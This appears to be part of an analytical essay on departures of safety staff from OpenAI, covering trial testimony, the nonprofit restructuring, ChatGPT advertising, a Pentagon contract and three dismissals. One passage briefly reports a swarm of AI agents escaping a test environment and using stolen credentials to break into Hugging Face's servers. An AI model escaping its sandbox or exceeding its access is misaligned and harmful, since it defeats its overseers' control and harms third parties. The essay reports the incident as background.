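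Campbell's farewell to colleagues clearly describes a mismatch, even though she joined after OpenAI had started selling products. The company hired her in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for its API. She later moved to Brundage's policy research team and worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience. She was glad that the company had supported such "slightly weird" research, and it broke her heart a little that she could see no place there to continue it.

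Campbell's case shows a weakness in the test. She joined to do one job and found another at the company that she cared about more. In 2024 she lost the purpose she had acquired after joining, so the date that matters is when she took up that work, which was probably after she was hired. Other late hires may also have found their purpose after joining, in which case counting early and late hires would understate how many people left because of mismatch.

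Campbell wrote that after Brundage's departure and the end of the team she could pursue the mission "more effectively externally". Taken alone, this is about where she could do the work. But she also wrote that some of the past year's changes and the loss of so many people who shaped the culture had unsettled her. She asked colleagues to remember that the mission was not simply to build AGI, to take seriously that the current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems, and to try to say true things even when they were inconvenient. People don't usually give such advice to colleagues they think already follow it, so she seems to have doubted where the company was going, though she accused nobody of dishonesty.

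### Campbell's testimony

On 7 May 2026 Campbell testified for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. The jury dismissed the suit eleven days later (Time, 2026). OpenAI had argued, among other defences, that Musk sued too late (KTVU's *Live updates*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't settle whether her account was accurate.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell told the jury she had been drawn to OpenAI by its mission to benefit humanity and had watched it become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. When her team was dissolved, OpenAI offered its members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She also worried that the directors who arrived after Altman's return in 2023 had less safety experience than those they replaced. About half of her team left rather than take another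 job there, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. That is a higher share than in Kim's study, where a third of acquired employees left within a year, but the comparison is loose because Campbell's team had to find new jobs even if they stayed, whereas most of the employees Kim studied could keep doing theirs.

Campbell's sworn account is harsher than her 2024 farewell message, at least as journalists reported it. Business Insider wrote that she believed OpenAI was abandoning its commitment to safety. That may be partly because lawyers for one side called her and chose what to ask, and because she had had eighteen months to reconsider. Still, her main points were already in the farewell message, so she didn't invent them for the trial. The Mendocino Voice reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team, but OpenAI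 had already disbanded it that May.

Some of Campbell's answers did not help Musk. She said that xAI, his own AI company, probably had an inferior approach to safety. Musk's side had called her as a witness, so her volunteering this makes the rest of her testimony easier to believe. She also explained why she had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return in November 2023. She feared that without him OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, including Brundage, but Campbell's signature, at least, was not an expression of confidence in Altman.

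OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI takes huge amounts of computing power, the kind the company got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's defence of its turn to products depends on the opposite view, that to fulfil its mission it must build the most advanced models and raise the money to do so. The charter's merge-and-assist clause supports Campbell, because it shows that OpenAI once accepted that the mission might succeed without its building AGI first. But her answer fits her own team's work better than that of Leike's team, which needed a great deal of computing power. People can disagree about this in good faith, and the exchange is as clear an example of mission mismatch as the trial produced.

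### GPT-4 in India

Other evidence at the trial concerned a safety procedure that people skipped. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before they were first released or used in products. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit and listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

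But some people in India seem to have used GPT-4 before that review. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book, Microsoft tested the model there without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. Fortune (2023) supports part of this account. Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, and Fortune reported in February 2023 that users in India appeared to have used it months earlier, presumably in the same test.

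Microsoft's paper could still be accurate, because the board may have reviewed GPT-4 between the test in India and the general release. Microsoft might also say that a limited test isn't a release, but that defence is weak because the paper describes a review before any "downstream deployment", and the people in India were using the model in a Microsoft product.

It is less clear that OpenAI broke a commitment. Microsoft ran the test, and the paper describing the board to the public came out about a year later, so the public had probably not yet received any promise about it. The board's rules were an arrangement between the two companies. OpenAI's safety staff could reasonably expect both to follow them, but that expectation was closer to an assumption they made when taking the job than to a specific promise. The most serious charge against Altman is that he kept the test from the directors,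 whose job was to oversee him.

Two other episodes involve the same safety board. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Murati described the other episode in sworn testimony, which Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no.

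Business Insider attributes a similar story to the former director Tasha McCauley, but says the model was GPT-4 Turbo and the incident was its launch in India. This probably merges two events. Users in India encountered the Bing chatbot around the end of 2022, and OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023. Toner and McCauley served on the same board and may have relied on the same documents, so their accounts are not independent. Murati's account is stronger evidence because she described a conversation she took part in.

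These episodes make it more believable that OpenAI's leaders treated safety procedures as optional, but they explain little about why Schulman, Brundage and Campbell left. None of the three mentioned a skipped review in their farewells. Campbell stayed for about two years after the test in India, and if the directors didn't know about it, many staff probably didn't either. She may have learned of it only later, which would help explain why she called the changes unsettling in 2024 but described them more like an abandonment of safety when she testified.

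## The nonprofit as a promise to recruits: the former employees' brief and the Musk trial

A year before Rosie Campbell testified, she and eleven other former OpenAI employees tried to tell the judge in Musk's lawsuit that the company had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people. Their claim is a serious problem for the mismatch explanation. Mismatch is innocent when an employer changes and a recruit's expectations don't. But if managers created those expectations to recruit people, abandoning the structure later looks a lot like breaking a promise.

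### What the twelve said

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The new company would run everything, and the nonprofit would become one of its shareholders. Musk's lawsuit sought to block the change. On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the court to accept an amicus brief, a filing by people who are not parties to a case, from twelve former OpenAI employees. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists them. Most had worked on safety or policy, and they include Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Richard Ngo.

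According to the brief, as summarised in Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025), OpenAI told staff that the nonprofit's control was "critical" to its mission. At an all-hands meeting in late 2020, Altman stressed that the nonprofit's oversight kept safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. Amodei's group was leaving at about that time, so Altman may have been reassuring people who wondered whether to follow. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* adds that some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted that oversight.

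Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so anyone who turned it down did so after OpenAI had begun selling access to its models. These recruits expected a company with customers and a nonprofit that could overrule it, so the turn to products is a poor explanation for their grievance.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Anthropic, attached his own declaration. He wrote that OpenAI had used its charter as "a smoke screen" to attract and keep idealistic people while putting no real check on its growth. He inferred this from Altman's response to the exit terms that threatened departing employees' equity. Altman had denied knowing about the terms, but documents with his signature later surfaced. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to staff about the terms and was probably lying about other things, including the charter. The signature counts against Altman's denial, though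 chief executives sign plenty of documents they haven't read closely. The inference from the exit terms to the charter is weaker, because a person can lie about embarrassing paperwork and still mean what he says about safety.

Markov's finances make his account more credible. He told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI shares and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. But he works for a competitor.

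The brief is better evidence of what OpenAI told recruits than of why they left. Saunders and Kokotajlo resigned months before the company announced the restructuring, so they can't have left because of it, although both may already have doubted that the nonprofit was really in control. Jan Leike, who did not sign the brief, also objected after he left. The Decoder quotes him calling the plan "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI".

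Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to admit the brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues. She was deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims, and at that stage a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then support a claim. Her refusal was therefore not a finding that the twelve were wrong.

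### What the founders were planning

According to The New Yorker, Altman gave early recruits a verbal assurance that OpenAI would stay a pure nonprofit. In an email to Musk on 20 November 2015, published by OpenAI (2024), he wrote that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and that researchers' employment contracts would refer to this requirement. If OpenAI followed through, its first researchers had a commitment in writing about who would control the release of dangerous technology, but not about OpenAI remaining a nonprofit.

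Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, thinks OpenAI's founders chose the nonprofit form mainly to recruit. She says in Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's controversial plan to abandon its nonprofit* that emails from the Musk case show their reasoning "really was driven by recruiting needs". A company can choose a structure to attract people and also believe in it, but if it uses that structure to recruit, it can hardly say later that recruits read too much into it.

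On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI had 55 people and should have 80 by January 2018 and 120 by January 2019. Nine days later Greg Brockman emailed Musk that OpenAI must be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit from 2018. Under these two plans, 40 of the 65 new people would have joined after the nonprofit phase ended.

Negotiations with Musk over a for-profit broke down that September, and he then wanted Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit. In a private journal that Musk's lawyers obtained, Brockman wrote on 6 November that he and Sutskever truly wanted the "b-corp" (a public benefit corporation). He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

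Musk's lawyers presented the entry as an admission that his co-founders were hiding their plans. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) published more of the journal and argued that Brockman was explaining why they should not make a promise they might break. The longer text supports OpenAI's reading of this sentence, since Brockman was trying to draft an honest statement, which began "right now we have these concerns". But in the same entry, he expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

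ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) reproduces part of what Judge Gonzalez Rogers wrote about the journal when she declined to decide the case without a trial. She cited evidence that Altman and Brockman had both gone on to assure Musk's side, in late 2017 and early 2018, that they supported the nonprofit. She thought Brockman's notes could be read to suggest that he intended to deceive. At that stage a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could read the evidence that way, so she did not find that he had intended to deceive anyone.

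Brockman was worried about what to tell Musk, a donor and co-founder, and the entry doesn't mention what to tell recruits. But it shows that one of OpenAI's leaders knew the difference between describing the present structure and committing to it, and thought it would be dishonest to claim to be committed while planning a conversion. OpenAI now says that by then the company clearly needed "a long-term solution other than remaining solely a non-profit indefinitely". It adds that Musk and his key staff knew what Brockman and Sutskever preferred, but doesn't mention OpenAI's own employees.

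By Brockman's standard, anyone who told a recruit in 2018 that OpenAI would remain a pure nonprofit was lying. It is unclear whether anyone did, because The New Yorker's "early recruits" may all have joined before the summer of 2017. A recruiter who said only that OpenAI was a nonprofit would have told the truth but left out what the recruit most needed to know.

### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI's main answer to the twelve was that nothing essential had changed. NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case* reports that a spokesperson told CNBC the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and the mission would stay the same. The spokesperson also said the for-profit arm would take the same form as Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked. That comparison is good rhetoric but doesn't answer the complaint. OpenAI had to break its word to adopt this structure, whereas Anthropic had never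 told its recruits that a nonprofit would control it.

A stronger argument is that the lab needed more money than donors would give. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the computing power a lab needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. In July he wanted to go from 600 GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that building AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. According to Brockman's notes, Musk had expected to be one donor among many and ended up giving 70 per cent of the cash. By December 2018 Musk was telling them to raise billions a year "immediately or forget it". So the founders had a real reason for changing the structure, and it was not greed in any simple sense.

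A need for capital can excuse a broken promise, but it doesn't show that no promise was made. It also justifies some changes better than others. It explains why OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. By 2025 the company was valued at $300 billion and had just closed a $40 billion funding round with the nonprofit still in control. It could raise that much under the old structure only by promising investors to get rid of it. Obsolete cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would have to return $20 billion if it did not convert by the end of the year.

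OpenAI can also point out that it announced the capped-profit arm in March 2019, so nobody who joined later could have thought they were joining a pure nonprofit. This is a good defence against later recruits who object to the for-profit arm itself, but not against the twelve, who wanted to preserve the structure OpenAI had announced. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which critics of the conversion published in April 2025, describes the nonprofit's control as one of the safeguards OpenAI adopted in 2019 to protect its charitable purpose. Advertising that control openly gave recruits more reason to count on it.

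### What the recapitalisation changed

OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that the twelve had objected to most. Since the recapitalisation of October 2025, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, has kept control of the new public benefit corporation through its power to appoint directors, though it owns only 26 per cent of the shares. Altman can therefore say that he kept his word on the point he stressed at the 2020 meeting.

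The nonprofit's financial claim did change. Under the 2019 structure, it was entitled to everything beyond the investors' capped returns. It now has an ordinary shareholding, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026, implying that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

Suppose the old caps added up to $1 trillion, a round figure invented for illustration. If the company is worth *V* trillion, the nonprofit would have received *V* − 1 trillion under the caps (or nothing, if *V* is below 1), and it receives 0.26*V* trillion now. The two amounts are equal when *V* = 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If the company is worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps and receives $130 billion now. If it is worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps and receives $2.6 trillion now.

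The new terms are therefore better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes extremely valuable, which is the case the caps were meant for. In 2020 Altman said that a successful AGI company might capture "all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". In May 2023, according to The Decoder, he was still telling the US Senate that OpenAI capped the profits of investors and employees. A recruit who believed AGI was coming and wanted the public to get most of the proceeds lost a lot in October 2025, even though the nonprofit became very rich.

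The value of the nonprofit's formal control is also uncertain. The board's failure to remove Altman in November 2023 supports Markov's complaint that the charter provided no real check. But Campbell, one of the twelve former employees, had signed the staff letter demanding his return. Employees who valued the nonprofit's authority helped defeat it the one time the board used it against the chief executive, and the investors who wanted to end that authority were in a stronger position afterwards.

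### A verdict about dates

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, for three weeks in April and May 2026. Musk had donated $38 million to OpenAI and accused Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust, meaning they had used charitable donations for other purposes. He also accused them of unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping with the breach. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and begun selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

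Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control, stopped paying when his co-founders refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor. Molo questioned Brockman about his journal, including the remark that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to turn the nonprofit into a company without Musk. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His testimony is consistent with the journal but conflicts with the evidence of assurances that Gonzalez Rogers had cited. The little that the jury heard from former safety staff included Campbell's testimony about the company's drift towards products.

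On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI, on the ground that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at that question, the first on the verdict form. California allows three years for a charitable trust claim, and Musk had filed on 5 August 2024, so his claim was late if it dated from before August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers said that it did, because he had stopped donating directly in 2017 and the company had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he at least didn't know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps.

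The jury's role was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains. She immediately adopted the jury's finding and dismissed both claims "as untimely", as quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, Michigan Public (2026) reports. The next day Musk announced an appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

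William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, disagreed, calling the decision substantive and saying it confirmed that OpenAI was a "not-for-profit, mission-driven organization". The jury made no such finding. A claim can be late whether or not it is true, so the verdict is little evidence of whether OpenAI kept its promises.

Savitt still has a small point. If Musk should have complained before August 2021, then OpenAI had not hidden the relevant changes from him, which counts against a secret conversion. But Musk had co-founded the organisation, and his former go-between, Shivon Zilis, joined its board after he left, so what he could have known is weak evidence of what a newly hired researcher could have known.

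Even a full verdict would not have settled whether Altman made promises to recruits. The claim was about the purpose of Musk's donations, so the jury could have decided that he gave money on condition that OpenAI stayed a charity without considering what Altman told job candidates. Altman might have made promises to staff even if the jury had found that nobody promised Musk anything.

### When a premise becomes a promise

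No court has ruled on what OpenAI promised its recruits, so any answer has to come from the public evidence. Four questions separate a promise from a mere hiring premise:

- Who made the statement? A chief executive or an official document can commit an organisation, while an enthusiastic interviewer usually can't.
- How specific was it? "We will stay a nonprofit" can turn out to be false, but "we care about humanity" hardly can.
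- Did people rely on it? Someone who accepted less pay or refused another job gave something up, and the employer gained from it.
- Did the lab withdraw it openly before acting against it? If so, it is normally a revised commitment and not a broken one.

Openly withdrawing a promise has a different effect when the promise was to remain the same. If OpenAI had openly cut the Superalignment team's computing budget, researchers who had not yet done the work could have left. But a promise to remain a nonprofit is a promise not to change, so even a frank announcement of the change breaks it. People who have already worked for less can't recover the pay they gave up.

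Someone who joined in 2016 therefore has the best case. If The New Yorker is right, Altman made a specific promise and people took pay cuts because of it. OpenAI ended the arrangement openly in 2019, so it was not concealing the change from then on, but it still broke the promise. OpenAI's defenders can reply that the promise assumed AGI would be affordable, and that staff who stayed after 2019, as Miles Brundage did, accepted the new terms.

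Few of the people whose departures made headlines in 2024 had been hired so early. John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever were there from the start, but Schulman praised the company's commitment to alignment research as he left, and Sutskever was one of the two people who had "truly" wanted the for-profit. The recruits with the strongest claim that the company broke a promise about the nonprofit are mostly not the ones who complained.

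Someone who joined OpenAI in 2021 can't complain that it had a for-profit arm and customers, because it already had both. But OpenAI had also made specific, official statements that a nonprofit controlled the company and that profits were capped. Anyone who turned down Anthropic to join OpenAI can easily show that they relied on these statements. However, most of them described the company's structure at the time and didn't promise to keep it. Calling the nonprofit's control "critical" comes closer to a promise, because a manager who calls a safeguard critical gives people good reason to think he won't remove it.

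OpenAI has kept the nonprofit's control, at least on paper, so the change that matters to a 2021 recruit is the loss of the profit caps. Since OpenAI announced its restructuring in December 2024 and completed it ten months later, that loss is best described as a revised commitment, unless someone told the recruit that the caps were permanent. Saunders and Kokotajlo left before the restructuring, while both safeguards were still in place. Their complaint has to be that the safeguards did not work, and the events of November 2023 gave them some reason to think so.

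The claim is weak for someone recruited in 2024. By then the board had publicly lost its fight with Altman, and any applicant could have asked what the nonprofit's control amounted to. The official description had not changed, so someone who joined that spring could still have taken it at face value, but OpenAI announced its plan to replace the structure later that year. But the investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 had made conversion a condition of the money, two months before the formal announcement. Someone who accepted an offer in those two months was joining a company that had agreed on a new structure with its investors and was still describing the old one to everyone else.

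## OpenAI in 2026: advertising, a military contract and three dismissals

Zoë Hitzig joined OpenAI in 2024, more than three years after the company began selling access to its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why two days later in a guest essay for The New York Times. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026) describes her as an economist and published poet with a junior fellowship at Harvard who helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she also guided safety policies. She knew she was joining a business, so the loss of an old research mission can't explain why she left.

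### The case against advertising in ChatGPT

SiliconANGLE reports that Hitzig accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in revenue, and she doesn't think advertising is wrong in itself. She objects to building an advertising business on what people have typed into ChatGPT, which she calls an "archive of human candor", and argues that doing so creates a serious risk of manipulation. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* mentions medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs, which users confided over several years when the chatbot carried no ads. An advertiser who knows that someone is afraid of a disease can do more harm than one who knows that they once looked at running shoes.

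OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, reports that the tests covered only logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers, at first in the United States and after 26 March in Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Hitzig doesn't expect these limits to last. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes her as writing that advertising gives OpenAI "strong incentives to override its own rules", and she compares the company's path to Facebook's. According to CIPPIC, this could happen because advertisers become a second, richer set of customers, and the developer gradually shifts from improving the tool for its users to shaping those users to suit advertisers.

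Her argument is a forecast. OpenAI could hardly have broken its advertising pledges on the first day of the test, so her resignation is no evidence about whether it keeps them. The forecast is fairly easy to check later. Someone could put the same questions to an account with ads and one without, and count how often each account's answers favour advertisers. They could also compare successive versions of the advertising policy, because answers that favoured advertisers under the present rule would break OpenAI's commitment, whereas openly loosening the rule would revise it.

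The Decoder emphasises that Hitzig doesn't trust her former employer to keep its promises. Dario Amodei's reason for leaving sounds similar, but he distrusted Altman because of particular conversations he remembered. In this argument, Hitzig distrusts a business model, whose incentives would act even on managers who sincerely meant their pledges. An economist could have made much the same argument about any company in OpenAI's position, so it may be right about advertising and still be very weak evidence about whether OpenAI's leaders are honest.

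### Was "last resort" a promise?

In 2024 Altman reportedly described advertising as a last resort for OpenAI's business. As chief executive he could have committed the company to avoiding ads, but his wording is hard to read as a promise because it left open running them one day. The arrival of ads therefore doesn't contradict it. To show that he broke his word, a critic would have to show that OpenAI still had other ways to pay its bills.

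A critic could argue that OpenAI turned to advertising before it was a last resort. According to The New Yorker's April investigation, the company's most recent funding round had raised more than $120 billion, the largest private round in history, and a company that can raise that much doesn't look as if it has run out of options. But the same article describes one of the fastest cash burns of any startup, and investors who put in that much money expect revenue to follow. Because people could argue for years about whether OpenAI had reached its last resort, Altman's phrase is better read as a preference, which the company openly dropped, than as a commitment.

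The remark could still have been part of what a new hire assumed on joining. Someone who took a job in 2024 that involved pricing models had some reason to think that ads were unlikely. Hitzig joined after OpenAI had turned to products but before it turned to advertising. Like Kim's ordinary hires, she could weigh the company's character before she accepted, but not a decision that it would put into effect two years later.

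A joining date therefore has to be compared with the timing of the particular change that the person objects to. Hitzig's exit looks like a mismatch with one decision in a field where she had worked. Her complaint may have been slightly wider, since SiliconANGLE reports that she believed OpenAI might no longer be interested in some of the bigger problems that AI poses for society.

### The end of the Mission Alignment team

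In the same week, the news site Platformer reported that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person Mission Alignment team. Tech Brew describes the team's job as keeping the development of AGI true to the company's founding mission. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, told Platformer that its research was "wrapping up" and that he would become OpenAI's chief futurist. The team was less than two years old and had been due to take over some projects from the AGI Readiness team, so some of this work may have lost the team responsible for it twice.

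Achiam's explanation is plausible for a research project, which can be finished. It fits less well with the purpose Tech Brew describes, because no one can finish keeping AGI true to a mission before AGI exists. The team may have had a narrower task than its name suggested. A team of seven may also have had little influence over a company that size, in which case closing it changed less than the headlines implied.

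The closure of the Mission Alignment team is weak evidence of a broken commitment. OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team computing power for four years, but no comparable pledge to Mission Alignment is publicly known. The closure also did not obviously drive anyone out, and Achiam himself stayed and took a new title.

It can be hard even to establish whether a team has closed. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had not disbanded the team, and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. TNW, which first published its article without asking OpenAI for comment,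 noted that nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

Both sides may be describing the same reorganisation. An employee who had joined because of a dedicated team might well see the change as a loss, while a manager could honestly reply that someone was still responsible for every part of the work. Whether promises were broken depends more on whether the assessments still happen and whether the people who make them can delay a release.

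### After the Pentagon agreement

At the end of February the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until a Friday afternoon to drop its bans on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Amodei refused. According to The New Yorker, hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter defending Anthropic, and Altman wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI shared Anthropic's ethical boundaries. He had already been negotiating with the Pentagon for at least two days. That Friday night he announced that the military would use OpenAI's models.

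OpenAI's policies once banned "military and warfare" uses, but the company had deleted that ban years earlier, so in 2026 nobody could hold it to the old wording. The memo gives stronger grounds for claiming a breach. It described a position and promised nothing about the future, but it was specific enough to be false. If OpenAI's contract contains both limits, staff can complain only that Altman kept quiet about the talks. If the contract lacks them, he misled people who were deciding whether to protest. The contract's wording and the Pentagon's interpretation of it would largely settle the question.

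The New Yorker counts at least two senior employees who left after the deal, one of them for Anthropic, but doesn't give their reasons. Two departures could be ordinary turnover. If OpenAI had 50 people at that level (an invented figure) and they left at the 18 per cent a year that SignalFire's data imply for the whole company, at least two would leave in about one month out of five even without the deal.

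The move to Anthropic is a little more informative than such moves usually are, because the two companies differed at the time on the point in dispute. It can't have been a protest against military work in general, because Anthropic had its own $200 million Pentagon contract, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president. The person may also simply have had a good offer.

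At a staff meeting, Altman rebuked employees who had raised concerns. He said they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Staff previously had more influence, over the abandoned idea of selling AGI to governments and over Altman's return in 2023.

He had also told The New Yorker that employees who disliked his choices needed to leave. This is harsh but clear, and a recruit who hears it before joining has little ground for complaint later. People who joined when threats to quit could still change a plan have lost influence they had reason to expect. But unless someone had promised them a say, that influence was only an assumption they made when they took the job, and the company broke no promise by ending it.

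### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

A mission mismatch explains why people choose to leave, but Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni did not choose to leave OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed them, and the company confirmed that day that it had parted ways with three researchers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

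The background is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical point of contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

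OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote that they had violated clear policies and that it had acted after "a thorough investigation", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In an internal memo, a research leader praised their contributions to safety and denied that the company had fired them for speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct". The company did not directly answer questions about which policies it meant.

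On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They asked the company to keep its public commitments to embed outside safety auditors and to keep its models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing. In its memo, OpenAI agreed with these recommendations.

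Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She wrote that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

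BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) treats the individual accounts as one accusation, but they rest on different kinds of evidence. Korbak and Wang described what someone at OpenAI told them, which the company can confirm or deny. Balesni inferred a motive, which he was in no better position to know than other outsiders.

| | Job | What seems to be in dispute | What would check it |
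|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR | Whether he told METR too much, or told it in the wrong way | His messages to METR, and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Balesni | Work on OpenAI's monitorability commitments | Whether he had approval to share materials and had removed the sensitive details | The materials before and after he edited them, and his exchanges with managers |
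| Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Whether she misused access to an executive's email | Her request to IT, the email logs and her message to the executive |

OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. When Fortune asked, the company did not link the dismissals to METR. Yet its spokesperson also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that such sharing was part of the complaint. That implication is closer to what Korbak says he heard.

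### Who misunderstood whom

An employer can also end a poor match. Altman had told The New Yorker earlier in the year that he was now "very happy to fire people quickly", and OpenAI's talk of needing a high degree of trust would fit a decision that three people no longer belonged there. But the company also accused them of breaking its rules. That accusation is false or exaggerated if OpenAI merely wanted different people, and if the accusation is true, the dismissals needn't have had anything to do with their views on safety.

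A third possibility is the honest misunderstanding that Morrison and Robinson call incongruence, except that here the employer feels betrayed. The letter calls the Hugging Face incident and its investigation "without precedent" and says internal policies "were being developed in ...". Korbak believed he was working within the company's policies and norms. If the rules changed from week to week, he could have broken one he had never seen, and OpenAI could sincerely have concluded that it couldn't trust him. This explanation fits Korbak's case best and Wang's worst, since OpenAI's rules on reading other people's email are unlikely to have been new.

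OpenAI could have good reasons for controlling how its staff talk to an auditor it has invited in. A message to METR might contain security flaws, legal advice or details of an unreleased model, and an audit is more credible when both sides keep a record of their communications. But an outside investigator depends on staff volunteering information it doesn't know to ask for. If staff don't know what will happen to them for doing so, METR or its successor will get careful answers to narrow questions.

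All three had posted on X in September, either calling on labs to slow the most advanced AI development ("pace the frontier") or raising safety concerns. How suspicious that is depends on how many of their colleagues had done the same. If OpenAI chose people only for mishandling information, the chance that all three would have posted such things is roughly the cube of the share of safety staff who had. If OpenAI was retaliating, it is close to certain. If nine in ten of the safety staff had posted something similar, the chance without retaliation is 73 per cent, so the pattern is only about 1.4 times as likely under retaliation. If half had, the chance is one in eight, and the pattern is about 8 times as likely under retaliation.

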